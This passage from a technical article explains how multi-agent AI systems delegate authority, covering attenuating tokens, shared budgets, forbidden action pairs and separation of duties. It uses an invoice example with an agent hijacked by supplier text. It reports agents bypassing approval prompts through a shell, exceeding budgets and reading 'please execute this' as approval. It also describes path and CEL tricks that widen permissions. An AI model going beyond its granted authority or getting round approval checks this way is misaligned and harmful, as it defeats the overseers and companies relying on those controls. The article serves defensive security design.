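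The weakness in this arrangement is that the reader needs drafting authority to pass it on, yet it is the agent most exposed to text from suppliers. The March version of Niyikiza's draft had a separate type of token for this situation, called a delegation token, whose holder could pass on a permission but not use it. Whoever received the usable token had to have a different key. This was fairly weak protection, because a hijacked reader that could generate a second key could issue the usable token to itself. The June version dropped the distinction between delegation tokens and usable ones. It is safer for the reader to report each amount to the orchestrator, which makes the drafter's token itself. The reader then has no drafting authority to misuse, although it can still report a false amount.

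### Paths, patterns and added arguments

The tools-and-arguments condition is the hardest to check. Comparing €4,800 with €3,000 is easy, but other limits are less straightforward.

File paths are a well-known source of errors. Suppose a token allows an agent to read `/data/*`, and the agent requests `/data/../payroll.csv`. The `..` means the folder above, so the request is for `/payroll.csv`. If the check treats `*` as any run of characters, the request matches and the agent reads a file outside the permitted folder.

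In the March draft, `*` couldn't match anything containing a slash, which blocks that request. But the draft also treated `/data/reports/*` as narrower than `/data/*`, which contradicts its own definition of `*`. `/data/reports/q3.pdf` matches the child's pattern but not the parent's, because the part after `/data/` contains a slash. A child could therefore read a file that its parent couldn't, even though the draft described its comparison rules as never accepting a wider child.

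The June version removed patterns from the built-in types. As an example of a type others could add, it describes a path limit that first resolves every `..` and then checks that the file is inside the permitted folder by comparing whole folder names. The March version of this example required only that the path begin with the folder's name, so a limit of `/data` would have admitted `/database/keys.txt`. Asor's format still has a plain prefix limit for argument values, so a limit of `/data/` would admit `/data/../payroll.csv`, which is outside the folder. Even with a correct comparison, a shortcut inside `/data` that points to the payroll file would pass, so the tool has to check where the shortcut leads.

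Expressive rules cause a different problem. To accept a child's rule, the enforcement point must establish that every value passing it would also pass the parent's. This is simple for ranges and lists, but for sufficiently expressive languages no program can settle every case. The March draft therefore compared the text of such rules. A regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters, counted as narrower than another only if the two were identical. For conditions in CEL, a small language for writing policies, the child had to copy the parent's condition and add its own in brackets. Without the brackets, an agent that held `amount < 10000` could pass on:

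```
(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000
```

The whole condition permits any amount below a million, even though its text begins with the parent's condition and appears to add to it, because `&&` (and) takes precedence over `||` (or). The June version removed both kinds of rule from the built-in types. Anyone who adds a new type must supply a comparison that always finishes, never accepts a child wider than its parent, and returns the same result in every implementation.

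Cautious comparisons also block some harmless requests. Suppose the reader, whose range is €0–3,000, tries to give the drafter a list of two permitted amounts, €1,200 and €1,850. Both are within the range, but the June rules don't allow a list to replace a range, so the finance system would reject the chain. The reader would have to make a separate token for each amount.

An enforcement point could avoid comparing rules by testing each call against every token in the chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent's effective authority in a way that supports this, as the overlap of the permissions at every step that haven't yet expired:

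*allowed = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ*

*Kᵢ* is the set of permissions recorded at step *i*. With this test, the request for `/data/reports/q3.pdf` fails because the parent's pattern excludes it, even if the child's pattern allows it. Macaroons get their guarantee in much the same way, since the service checks every condition. However, nobody discovers an overly broad token until an agent tries to use the excess permissions. For short chains, doing both checks seems sensible.

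Adding a restriction can also break the subset relation. In Niyikiza's format, once a tool has any argument limits, the enforcement point rejects every argument that the token doesn't list. Suppose a parent's token limits only the invoice and the amount, and a child's token adds a limit on the bank account. The child's token then permits only calls that include an account, all of which the parent's token forbids, so the enforcement point must refuse the child's token. For a child to be able to limit the account, the root issuer has to list it from the start and allow any value. Asor's format leaves unlisted arguments unrestricted, so the same addition is valid there.

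### Other places to keep the ceiling

Asor's Agent Delegation Chain was first published separately from Niyikiza's work but shares most of its mechanisms, and Asor hopes that the two will converge. It uses dotted names for operations, so `crm.*` covers `crm.read` but not `crmx.read`. When an agent makes a child token, the format limits it to the overlap between the parent's authority and the request. If the reader had a €3,000 limit and requested €4,800 for the drafter, a compliant program would produce a token for €3,000. This is convenient, but the drafter might not discover the lower limit until a payment failed. Asor also gives tokens an optional reference to a revocation list, which Niyikiza leaves to others.

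A system that runs all its agents itself may not need signed tokens. *Authority Is Not a String* describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that works inside the open-source toolkit Pi. The host program keeps a separate store of permissions for each agent, limited by the task's fixed ceiling. To start a sub-agent, the orchestrator specifies a role, a subtask and the requested permissions. The host checks these permissions against the ceiling and starts the sub-agent in its own process.

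CapScope checks the orchestrator's own calls against a different set of permissions. The orchestrator can therefore delegate something it can't do itself, as the holder of a March delegation token could. In the invoice task, an orchestrator could assign drafting without being able to draft. The fixed ceiling still prevents a hijacked orchestrator from creating a sub-agent with permissions beyond that ceiling. But the orchestrator chooses the subtask and the permissions in the same model output, so hostile text could influence which permissions within the ceiling the sub-agent receives.

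Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep the ceiling in a database of relationships. One record might represent the clerk's delegation to the orchestrator, and another the orchestrator's delegation to the reader. Each record can carry a condition. In one example, an employee lets an agent read her mailbox only while the agent operates inside the company network. At each request, the system follows these records, checks their conditions and applies the company's existing access rules. Ibrahim and Li built the design on OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system, and prove that adding the delegation records preserves the existing policy.

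A shared database keeps permissions current. If the clerk loses access to invoices at 10:30, the next check can take that into account. A token made at 10:12 still contains the old limits, so the finance system would have to look up the clerk's access separately. But every enforcement point has to consult the database, which is hard to arrange when the agents belong to different companies. The database is probably the better choice within one company, and signed chains are most useful where no shared service exists.

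### How many handovers to allow

A root token can also limit the number of handovers. With a maximum depth of 2, the orchestrator can make a token for the reader and the reader can make one for the drafter, but the drafter can't make another. The limit is partly to stop very long chains from overloading the enforcement point. Niyikiza also argues that the finance system relies on the judgement of every agent in the chain. A hijacked agent can do damage by narrowing authority. If one of the ten invoices were fraudulent, a hijacked reader could give the drafter a token for that invoice alone. The payment would then be the one the attacker wanted, even though the chain met all six conditions.

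Asor recommends a low maximum delegation depth, such as 5. Large teams that repeatedly divide their work may need more, and a tight limit can backfire. Suppose the drafter needs help but has reached the maximum depth. It can't make a narrower token for a helper, but it can lend the helper its own key or make calls on the helper's behalf. The helper can then use all of the drafter's permissions, and the log shows only the drafter.

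In the March version of the draft, Niyikiza advised issuers to allow only the minimum depth a workflow requires. The June version recommended some margin and warned that tight limits encourage agents to reuse broad tokens. The later advice is more convincing, since a depth limit controls how many tokens agents make, not how many agents influence the result. A depth limit also does little to control the size of a team. If each agent delegates to ten others, a chain five handovers deep ends in 100,000 agents. Asor leaves limits on this growth to whoever runs the system that issues the tokens.

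The two drafts also count depth differently, although both call the field `del_max_depth`. A value of 2 permits a chain of three tokens in Niyikiza's format but only two in Asor's. A finance system that applied Asor's rule to the invoice chain would refuse the payment drafter.

### Which formats are standards

No standards body has adopted a format that lets an agent narrow its own token and lets anyone verify the whole delegation chain. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles a single handover well, but that no deployed standard verifies a chain of several handovers.

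The name of an IETF draft begins with `draft-ietf` if a working group has adopted it, while an individual's proposal carries its author's name. The adopted drafts in IETF's *References from draft-niyikiza-oauth-attenuating-agent-tokens* cover transaction tokens, identity across organisations and the identity of running software, but none defines attenuating tokens. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes another verifiable record of delegation. Its authors work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, but it too is an individual submission.

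| Format | Standing |
|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Published by the IETF in 2020 |
| Structured authorization requests (RFC 9396) | Published by the IETF in 2023 |
| Transaction tokens | Draft adopted by an IETF working group |
| Raut's extension for agents | Individual draft, May 2026 |
| Niyikiza's attenuating tokens | Individual draft, revised June 2026 |
| Asor's delegation chain | Individual draft, September 2026 |
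| Liu and colleagues' chain delegation | Individual draft, March 2026 |
| Biscuit | Specification from the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organisation |
| Macaroons | Research design from 2014 |

Niyikiza's draft expires on 17 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it. Niyikiza's company, Tenuo, has a working implementation. Its automated checks of the comparison rules found no errors with up to eight limits and eight values, but the formal verification isn't finished. A company that needs delegation chains today can use token exchange and trust its own server to narrow each token. A company that chooses one of the individual drafts should expect the format to change.

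### What a ceiling leaves open

An agent that copies all of its authority to every sub-agent satisfies the subset rule. The June draft explicitly allows this, because an agent may need to hand its work to another process. Attenuation makes least privilege possible, but a person or program still has to choose narrow limits. The subset rule also doesn't tighten a loose root grant. If the root token had no limit on amounts, the reader could delegate authority for payments below a million euros, and the delegation would correctly pass every check because it is narrower than the root grant.

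A sub-agent can also misuse the authority it was legitimately given. The hijacked reader tried and failed to authorize €4,800, but it could have authorized €2,900. Niyikiza's tokens don't control which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order or how often. For payments, the enforcement point must reject any signed request it has seen before, so that an attacker can't replay a captured one. But the drafter can still sign a new, valid request for the same invoice.

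A ceiling limits what a sub-agent can obtain for itself, but not what other agents tell it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) examines companies that share data while keeping control over its use. In its design, the data's owner sets a ceiling for any sub-agent that another company's agent may employ, and that agent can narrow the ceiling further. But an agent that has already read the data can repeat it to the sub-agent. If the orchestrator pastes a supplier's bank details into the reader's instructions, the reader receives them even though it has no access to the supplier register.

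Several agents can also do together what none of them may do alone. If no single agent may both read bank details and email outsiders, an orchestrator could let one sub-agent read the details and another send email. Each would obey the ban, but the first could pass the details to the second, which could email them out. Similarly, a parent that can both propose and approve a payment could give each right to a different sub-agent without breaking the subset rule.

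Niyikiza cites *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), in which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero argue that each delegation should make responsibility and trust explicit, as well as authority. A signed chain records which key passed on which permission, but it doesn't establish who is responsible for a bad payment when the reader supplied the amount, the drafter submitted it and the orchestrator chose both agents.

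Money is even harder to divide, because spending reduces what remains. Suppose only €3,000 of the €20,000 allowance is left, and the orchestrator gives two drafters valid tokens for €3,000 each. Both tokens are narrower than their parent, but *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that attenuation alone can't determine which drafter may spend the remaining money.

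## Limits shared by many agents

Suppose the orchestrator starts three payment drafters to process the 40 invoices faster. It gives each one a token with the same limits as its own grant, €5,000 per draft and €20,000 in total. All three tokens satisfy the subset rule, because none permits more than its parent does. But if each drafter uses its whole allowance, together they draft €60,000 under a task that allows €20,000.

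The subset rule compares each child with its parent and never adds the children together. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for distributed agents, adds the missing condition. The budgets of all children working at the same time must fit within what the parent has left:

*b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B_remaining*

A token can't enforce a shared limit by itself. *AIP* (2026), a proposed protocol for delegation between agents, puts a spending ceiling in each token, but the check at each call doesn't account for what the holder has already spent. The protocol leaves tracking the total to the surrounding software.

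Showing agents the running total can reduce overuse of a shared limit without preventing it. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave teams of three agents a task with a limit of 20 command runs for the whole team. Ordinary teams made 57 to 72 runs in each of five trials. When Heng showed them the live count, the median fell from 70 runs to 29, but four of the five teams still exceeded the limit. Software that refused the 21st run stopped every team at exactly 20. Fixed quotas of 14 runs for one agent and 6 for another also held in all five trials. Each arrangement had only five trials, but the difference between showing the count and enforcing the limit was large.

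The software also has to count the actions that the limit covers. In an earlier round, Heng's guard monitored an internal ledger instead of the commands, and teams issued 22 to 67 commands despite the limit of 20.

### Splitting the money or counting it

The simplest remedy is to give each drafter a third of the allowance, about €6,667. A separate enforcement point can keep count for each drafter without contacting the others, and the total can't exceed €20,000. But suppose one drafter has three invoices of €4,000 each, €12,000 in all, and the other two have nothing to pay. It drafts the first payment and fails on the second, with €16,000 of the task's allowance unused. The orchestrator could divide the money by need instead, but only if it has the amounts before it starts the drafters.

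A shared counter avoids the waste. One service holds the remaining amount, and each drafter must reserve money there before it drafts. The service has to check the balance and subtract from it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, with €4,000 left, two drafters could each read that balance, draft a €4,000 payment, and write back zero. The task would then have overspent by €4,000, but the zero balance would look correct.

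Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this kind of race with agents that delegated work in parallel. The program overspent in all 30 runs without protection, but never with a properly locked counter. Khan also catalogued 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, and linked 11 incidents in the catalogue to this race. One remedy Khan tested represents a budget as a value that the programming language prevents code from copying, so a program that gives the same money to two agents doesn't compile.

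A drafter that loses its connection to the counter has to stop. This causes little trouble in the invoice task, because all three drafters submit their work to one finance system, which can keep the total itself. It is more of a problem if the drafters work for subsidiaries with separate finance systems.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* combines the two remedies, using an older database technique called escrow. Each drafter starts with its own share and can transfer what it doesn't need. The sender's system deducts the money before the recipient can use it, so neither can spend it while it is in transit. A drafter that loses contact can still spend its share but can't obtain more.

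The table compares the methods, assuming that every invoice is for €4,000 and that a drafter with work has three of them.

| Method | Drafted if all three have work | Drafted if only one has work | A drafter that loses contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A €20,000 token each | €36,000 | €12,000 | continues |
| Fixed thirds | €12,000 | €4,000 | continues within its third |
| Shared counter | €20,000 | €12,000 | stops |
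| Thirds with transfers | up to €20,000 | €12,000 | continues within its current share |

For most companies I would choose the shared counter, because a drafter that stops for ten minutes does less harm than one that overspends. Transfers are worth the extra complexity only when agents must keep working through network failures.

### Retries after a timeout

Suppose a drafter reserves €4,000, submits the draft and gets no reply. However long it waits, the drafter can't tell whether the request never arrived or the finance system created the draft and the reply was lost. If the counter returns the €4,000 to the pool after a minute, another drafter can spend it, and the first draft may still go through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* describes a grant for two paid actions that produces three this way, although every step of the allocation looked correct.

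Its remedy is to keep the money reserved until the finance system either confirms the draft or certifies that it never accepted the request and will refuse it if it arrives late. Every euro therefore stays in one of six categories:

*available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued*

If nobody can ever establish what happened, the system permanently deducts the €4,000 from the task's allowance. This design stayed within the budget in every case examined, both in computer searches of small models and in tests that deliberately crashed the software. It assumes that agents cannot bypass the enforcement point and that the system knows each action's maximum cost. A payment has a stated amount, but the cost of a call to a language model is harder to predict. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, and it can't guarantee a limit for reasoning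 models, whose providers also charge for hidden text.

Reservation keeps the total within the limit, but it doesn't stop the company from paying the same invoice twice. To prevent that, software normally attaches the same operation identifier to the first attempt and every retry. A finance system that recognizes the identifier can return the earlier result instead of creating a second draft. This works well for conventional programs because they send the same request again.

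Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan, with different arguments or a different tool, instead of resending the same request. For instance, it could replace the €4,000 draft with two of €2,000. These requests have new identifiers, so nothing identifies them to the finance system as retries. The first €4,000 is still reserved, so the new drafts need another €4,000 from the allowance. The task stays within €20,000, but the supplier may end up with €8,000 of drafts for a €4,000 invoice.

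The finance system could prevent this by tracking the invoice as well as the request. It would refuse any draft that brought the total for invoice A-117 above the amount owed, however the agent divided the payment. Other tasks may have no such number to track. If an agent orders printer paper, gets no reply and orders a different brand from another shop, only someone who knows how much paper the office wanted can tell whether the second order is a mistake.

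### Authority from two parents

An agent can also accumulate authority by working for two other agents. Suppose one orchestrator handles payments and lets a shared assistant read suppliers' bank details. Another handles suppliers' questions and lets the same assistant email outsiders. Each grant is within that orchestrator's own authority, but the assistant can now both read bank details and email outsiders, a combination neither orchestrator granted.

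*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies the intersection rule to hard limits set by several parties, so the agent may do only what all of them allow. If the payments orchestrator forbids emailing outsiders, the assistant may not email them on anyone's behalf. This rule is right for prohibitions but would be too strict for grants. One grant covers only reading and the other only email, so intersecting them would leave the assistant unable to do anything.

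A more useful arrangement keeps the grants separate and requires the assistant to name the one it relies on in each request, much as Hardy's capabilities tied each of the compiler's writes to a particular permission. The assistant could then read bank details only for the payments task and send email only for the other. But it could still remember an account number from the first task and include it in an email for the second. To prevent that, the company would have to give the assistant a separate memory for each task or enforce each parent's prohibitions across both tasks.

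Money needs a different rule because separate sums can be added. An agent that receives €4,000 from each of two parents may spend €8,000, unless both parents passed on the same €4,000. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* therefore traces each share back to the original grant. An agent can merge shares only if they come from the same grant and don't overlap, and merging removes them from their previous holders in the same step.

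### Harmless permissions that combine badly

Reading bank details and emailing outsiders are both ordinary parts of the work, and the danger lies in doing one after the other. *Bounded Agents* handles such cases with the lists of forbidden pairs that its sub-agents inherit. Its enforcement point records every type of action taken during a session and checks each new request against that history. An action of type *t* is allowed only if:

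*{s, t} ∉ X for every s ∈ H*

*H* is the set of action types already used in the session, and *X* is the set of forbidden pairs. Because the history covers the whole session, an orchestrator can't avoid the ban by having one sub-agent read the details and another send the email. Some leaks take three steps, such as reading a file, copying its contents into a new document and sending that to a colleague. The system catches these with ordered lists of three or more actions.

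*Bounded Agents* proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome if several assumptions hold. Each prohibited outcome must require some pair of action types, and the list of forbidden pairs must include at least one pair that the outcome requires. The list must stay fixed during the session. The enforcement point must also admit actions one at a time, for the same reason that a counter needs indivisible reservations. Otherwise, if one sub-agent asked to read and another asked to send at the same moment, both checks could run against an empty history and both actions would be allowed.

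The experiments support the proof and show that protection depends on which pairs the list includes. In InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in tool results, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing. Of the 510 attacks that caused harm directly, 60.4% still succeeded against the full list because they needed only one permitted action.

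A second test, on AgentDojo, inserted the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model resisted. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded 75–100% of the time without a defence, and none succeeded with the defence in place. Each domain had its own list of three to seven pairs, so the result gives little evidence about harmful combinations missing from the lists.

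The protection also blocked legitimate work. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 were tested on 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack. With the protection, they completed 8.6 percentage points fewer of the users' tasks when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions, and 13.9 points fewer when the system refused those actions outright. These figures reflect all of the system's checks, including one that compares each action with the declared task.

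Even a complete list leaves two gaps. First, the history ends with the session, so an agent can read bank details in one session and email them in the next. Second, *Bounded Agents* also proves that the damage an agent can do never increases from one handover to the next, but only along a single chain. The proof doesn't add up what sibling agents can do, so the three drafters with €20,000 each would satisfy that rule.

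### Limits on accumulated information

Surapani and colleagues identify two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization: limits on what an agent accumulates over many permitted actions, which they call aggregation bounds, and enforcement when the agent calls a tool. They checked ten families of mechanisms, from login credentials to sandboxes, against seven requirements. Eight families offered no coverage of aggregation bounds and two offered partial coverage, the worst result for any requirement.

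Their requirement concerns information, which is harder to limit than money. An assistant that can see a person's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer a relationship that none of them reveals alone. In the invoice task, one invoice shows what the company paid for one delivery, but 40 together may reveal which supplier gives it the largest discounts. Forbidding a pair of actions doesn't help, because the agent is repeating a single type of action. A counter could cap the number of invoices it reads, but two related invoices may reveal more than 20 unrelated ones. Information-flow control can record which invoices contributed to a summary, but not how much the summary reveals.

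Tokens that agents narrow offline can't close this gap, because a token records what its issuer permitted at the time, not what other agents have done since. Suppose €4,000 remains, and two drafters that can't communicate each hold a valid token for it. The first drafter's token looks the same whether or not the second has already spent the money, so any rule that lets the first drafter spend when the money is available will also let it spend when the money is gone. The company must either assign the €4,000 to one drafter beforehand or make both consult a shared record.

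Assigning each agent a share of a limit in advance works for money because one drafter can't spend another's share. It works badly for information because sub-agents that each read ten invoices can pool what they learned in a few messages. Limiting what they learn together would require a shared history and a way to judge what the combined facts reveal. Surapani and colleagues found no existing mechanism that sets such a limit based on the task. They list partial measures, including caps on queries, restrictions on the purposes for which an agent may use data, and human approval before it releases a sensitive conclusion.

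## Separation of duties: when an outcome needs two parties

Spending limits and lists of forbidden pairs control what agents can do together, but a company may not want any agent to release even a small payment on its own. Separation of duties requires at least two independent principals for a sensitive outcome, usually one that proposes an action and one that approves it. In the invoice task, the agent drafts payments and somebody else releases them, so an attacker has to get past both.

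### From accounting to access control

The rule began in accounting, and banks and armies have long used it under the name "two-man rule". In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007) trace its first appearance in computer security to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, which called it separation of privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with observing that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it.

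In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson explained why businesses in particular need separation of duties. A computer can check that its records agree with one another, but it usually can't check that they match the world, for example that a delivery arrived. Companies therefore have different people order the goods, compare the invoice with the order, check the delivery, and authorize payment. A false record has to get past several people who each saw a different part of the transaction. Two agents that read the same invoice don't provide this protection, because they saw the same part.

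Role-based access control, which spread in the 1990s, gave companies a convenient way to apply separation of duties. Administrators can declare two job roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody may hold both.

Official rules require separation of duties in many settings. Control AC-5 in SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to decide which duties need different people, document them, and set access permissions to match. US drug regulations are more specific. Under 21 CFR 1311.125, a medical practice that prescribes controlled drugs electronically must name at least two people to manage access to the software. After one of them enters the data that lets a doctor sign prescriptions, the other must confirm it with a two-factor login, and the doctor can then sign alone.

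### Static, session and per-object rules

A static rule forbids anyone from holding both roles. Sybase's database documentation gives the example of a company that doesn't want one user to have both the `payment_requestor` and `payment_approver` roles.

A session rule lets someone hold two roles but not use them at the same time. In another of Sybase's examples, an employee can be both a senior auditor and an equipment buyer but can't activate both at once.

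A per-object rule depends on the history of each item. For example, an employee may draft and approve payments, but may not approve a payment he or she drafted. The system has to record who performed each step, which the other two forms don't require.

The table applies the three forms to an employee, Dana, who works with payments 12 and 13.

| What Dana does | Static | Session | Per object |
|---|---|---|---|
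| Drafts payment 12 and approves it in the same session | refused | refused | refused |
| Drafts payment 12, logs out, logs in again and approves it | refused | allowed | refused |
| Drafts payment 12, logs out, logs in again and approves payment 13, which a colleague drafted | refused | allowed | allowed |
| Drafts payment 12, moves permanently from the drafting role to the approving role, and approves payment 12 | allowed | allowed | refused |

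The standard for role-based access control calls the session form "dynamic separation of duty". Li and colleagues object that it doesn't separate duties, because one person can finish the whole task by logging in twice. In the last row, Dana never holds both roles at once but still performs both steps, a gap in the static form that Li and colleagues also describe. A company can close this gap by cancelling Dana's unfinished drafts when the role changes, or by keeping a history for those drafts.

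The per-object form usually suits agents best, because a session may last only minutes and an orchestrator can start another at any time. The history must be attached to the payment so that it remains available after the agent that drafted the payment has shut down.

### How separation differs from least privilege and advice

Least privilege limits an agent to the rights its job requires, but a job can require more rights than one agent should hold. If a company asks one agent to pay suppliers from start to finish, least privilege permits the agent to both draft and release payments. Separation of duties would require the company to divide the job. Conversely, a company can properly separate the drafter from the approver and still violate least privilege by letting each read far more invoices than it needs. Li and colleagues see the session form of separation of duties as a kind of least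 privilege, since it reduces what a user can do at any one moment.

Separation also requires that the action can't proceed without approval. A reviewer whose objection the agent can ignore is only an adviser, and a model can also ignore an instruction to ask first. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three language models to seek explicit approval before any dangerous operation, then had each judge 150 cases five times. The models allowed 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. One model treated the words "please execute this" as approval and allowed every openly dangerous operation. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, the models gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7–71.3% of cases.

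Jing also built a gate outside the model, with separate components to plan, judge, execute and audit each action. On a larger set of 313 cases, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent acted directly and 7.7% with the full system, which also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. Much of the protection came from a sandbox, which restricts what a running program can reach. Without it, 30.8% of attacks succeeded. The gate could misjudge a disguised command, but the sandbox still limited what the command could do.

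A single setting can turn a binding review into advice. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which a reviewing model examines any action that the system can neither undo nor confine in advance. If the reviewer objects and the agent insists, the two exchange arguments, and a person decides if they still disagree. For unattended sessions, the operator chooses in advance a yes or no answer that replaces the person's decision. The default is no, which makes the review binding. If the operator chooses yes, an agent that keeps insisting can act despite the reviewer's objection.

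### The requirement as a formula

The general requirement is that no group of fewer than *k* principals can complete the task. Suppose the task needs permissions *p₁* to *pₙ*, and *P(u)* is the set of permissions that principal *u* holds. Li and colleagues call a system safe if every choice of *k* − 1 principals satisfies:

*P(u₁) ∪ P(u₂) ∪ … ∪ P(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, p₂, …, pₙ}*

Any *k* − 1 principals who pool their permissions must still lack at least one of the permissions required. When *k* = 2, this means no principal can do everything alone.

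The main example is Clark and Wilson's purchase, which has four steps. The company requires at least three people across the four steps, and at least two across ordering and payment. Alice's roles let her check deliveries and authorize payments, and Bob's let him place orders and record invoices. Neither can both order and authorize payment, so the two-person requirement is met. But together they can complete all four steps without a third person, which violates the three-person requirement.

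Exclusive roles enforce this requirement only indirectly, because they limit which roles a person holds rather than what the person can do. Li and colleagues show that three constraints are enough in the example. Nobody may hold two of the warehouse, accounting and finance roles, and nobody in finance may also hold the engineering role or the quality role, both of which can place orders. This works only while the roles keep their present permissions. If an administrator later lets the finance role place orders, everyone in finance can order goods and pay for them without breaking a constraint.

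Checking the requirement directly can be slow. For *k* = 2, a program checks each principal in turn. For larger values it has to check groups, and 1,000 principals form 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion groups of four. Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means a program can quickly confirm that a given group violates the requirement, but no known method can quickly find such a group or rule one out in every case.

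Companies like exclusive roles because checking whether anyone holds two of them is fast. But someone must also verify that the chosen constraints guarantee the requirement, which is also coNP-complete, even when every constraint is a simple pair and *k* is 2. Li and colleagues point out that a company can use a general-purpose logic solver for this, and such solvers often do well in practice. For most agent systems, which need two parties and have few roles, the computation is probably less difficult than getting an accurate list of what each agent can do.

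### How AuthorityLens counts the parties

An agent's listed permissions can be a poor guide to what it can do. An agent that isn't allowed to use the file-editing tool can often change the same file with a shell, a tool that runs typed commands. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) therefore start with outcomes, such as "this file outside the project folder is gone", and ask which principals can cause them.

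For each outcome, the analysis identifies every smallest sufficient set, meaning a group of principals that can achieve the outcome together but would fail if any member dropped out. For example, a bank may want to compensate a client. If a case handler can pay directly, the set is {case handler}. If a reviewer must approve each payment, the set becomes {case handler, reviewer}. If nobody has access to payments, there is no such set.

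An outcome may have several sufficient sets, and the smallest determines how much separation the system enforces:

*m(x) = the number of principals in the smallest sufficient set for outcome x*

If a company requires two people for payments, *m* must be at least 2 for every outcome in which money leaves the company. If an agent can use even one forgotten route alone, *m* falls to 1, no matter how many reviewers the other routes require.

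Chen and colleagues also score each principal's authority. For each outcome, a principal scores 1 if it can achieve the outcome alone, 1/2 if its smallest set has two members, 1/3 if it has three, and 0 if the principal can't contribute. Its authority is the average over all outcomes. Requiring a reviewer lowers the agent's score, but adding another agent that can do the same work alone doesn't change it.

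### What 13 configurations allowed

Chen and colleagues applied the method to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. They defined 599 outcomes, from reading credentials to deploying software, and gave each a fixed starting state and a test for success. They then inspected the source code of one version of each product and ran the operations in controlled environments. The table shows how many outcomes needed one, two or three principals under each of the 13 configurations.

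| Configuration | One | Two | Three | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 |
| Codex, model approves | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, build mode | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| OpenCode, planning mode | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Gemini, default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 |
| Gemini, default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 |
| Gemini, automatic edits | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 |
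| Gemini, automatic edits with model review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 |
| Gemini, "Yolo" (few prompts) | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 |
| Gemini, "Yolo" with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 |
| Gemini, planning mode | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 |
| Gemini, planning mode with model review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 |

Switching Codex to full access raised the number of reachable outcomes only from 597 to 599, but it raised the share that the assistant could reach alone from 53% to 100%. The switch therefore mainly removes the second party, since it adds almost no new abilities.

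OpenCode's planning mode did not change which outcomes the agent could reach in the test. It stops the main agent from using the ordinary editing tool, but the agent keeps its shell and can also start a sub-agent that is allowed to edit. Gemini's planning mode removes the shell, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

Agents could also avoid some approval prompts. Codex normally asks for approval before a forced deletion, but an assistant could open a shell without approval and type the deletion there, where Codex didn't check again. This let the assistant delete files inside the project folder without a reviewer. The sandbox still blocked deletions outside the folder, so those needed approval. OpenCode's check on files outside the project had a similar weakness, and because it had no sandbox, its agent could delete those files without approval. Chen and colleagues reported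 the findings to both developers in September 2026. As in Jing's tests, a check on the wording of commands was much stronger when a sandbox backed it up.

Adding agents did not necessarily separate duties. Each sub-agent that Codex started had the same authority score as the main assistant, 0.764 in the modes with approval. OpenCode has a sub-agent meant only for exploring code, yet it could achieve all 537 reachable outcomes alone. By contrast, adding model review to Gemini's "Yolo" mode lowered the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468, because the assistant needed the reviewer for most outcomes.

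A reviewer can also have more authority than its profile suggests. The model that approves actions in Codex has a "read-only" profile, yet it could achieve 134 outcomes alone. Most were reads, but it could also undo uncommitted changes in a database through a connection that was already open. The assistant could achieve the same outcomes alone, so the reviewer's access didn't reduce the separation in this test. But in a payments system, an approver that can also draft payments would undermine the two-party rule. Eisenach and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their reviewing model no tools.

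The counts describe what is possible and don't measure how well the reviewers work. Chen and colleagues supplied the approvals as inputs, so a reviewer who accepts everything counts as much as a careful one. They also weighted all outcomes equally, although deleting a scratch file matters less than copying a password. An undiscovered route could make the real separation weaker than the table shows. A company that uses the method should look up the few outcomes it cares about and give the averages little weight.

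### One orchestrator behind two agents

Agents make it easy to satisfy a two-party rule without a second party. Jing quotes an industry analysis that says separation works because "a human cannot approve their own request", whereas agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

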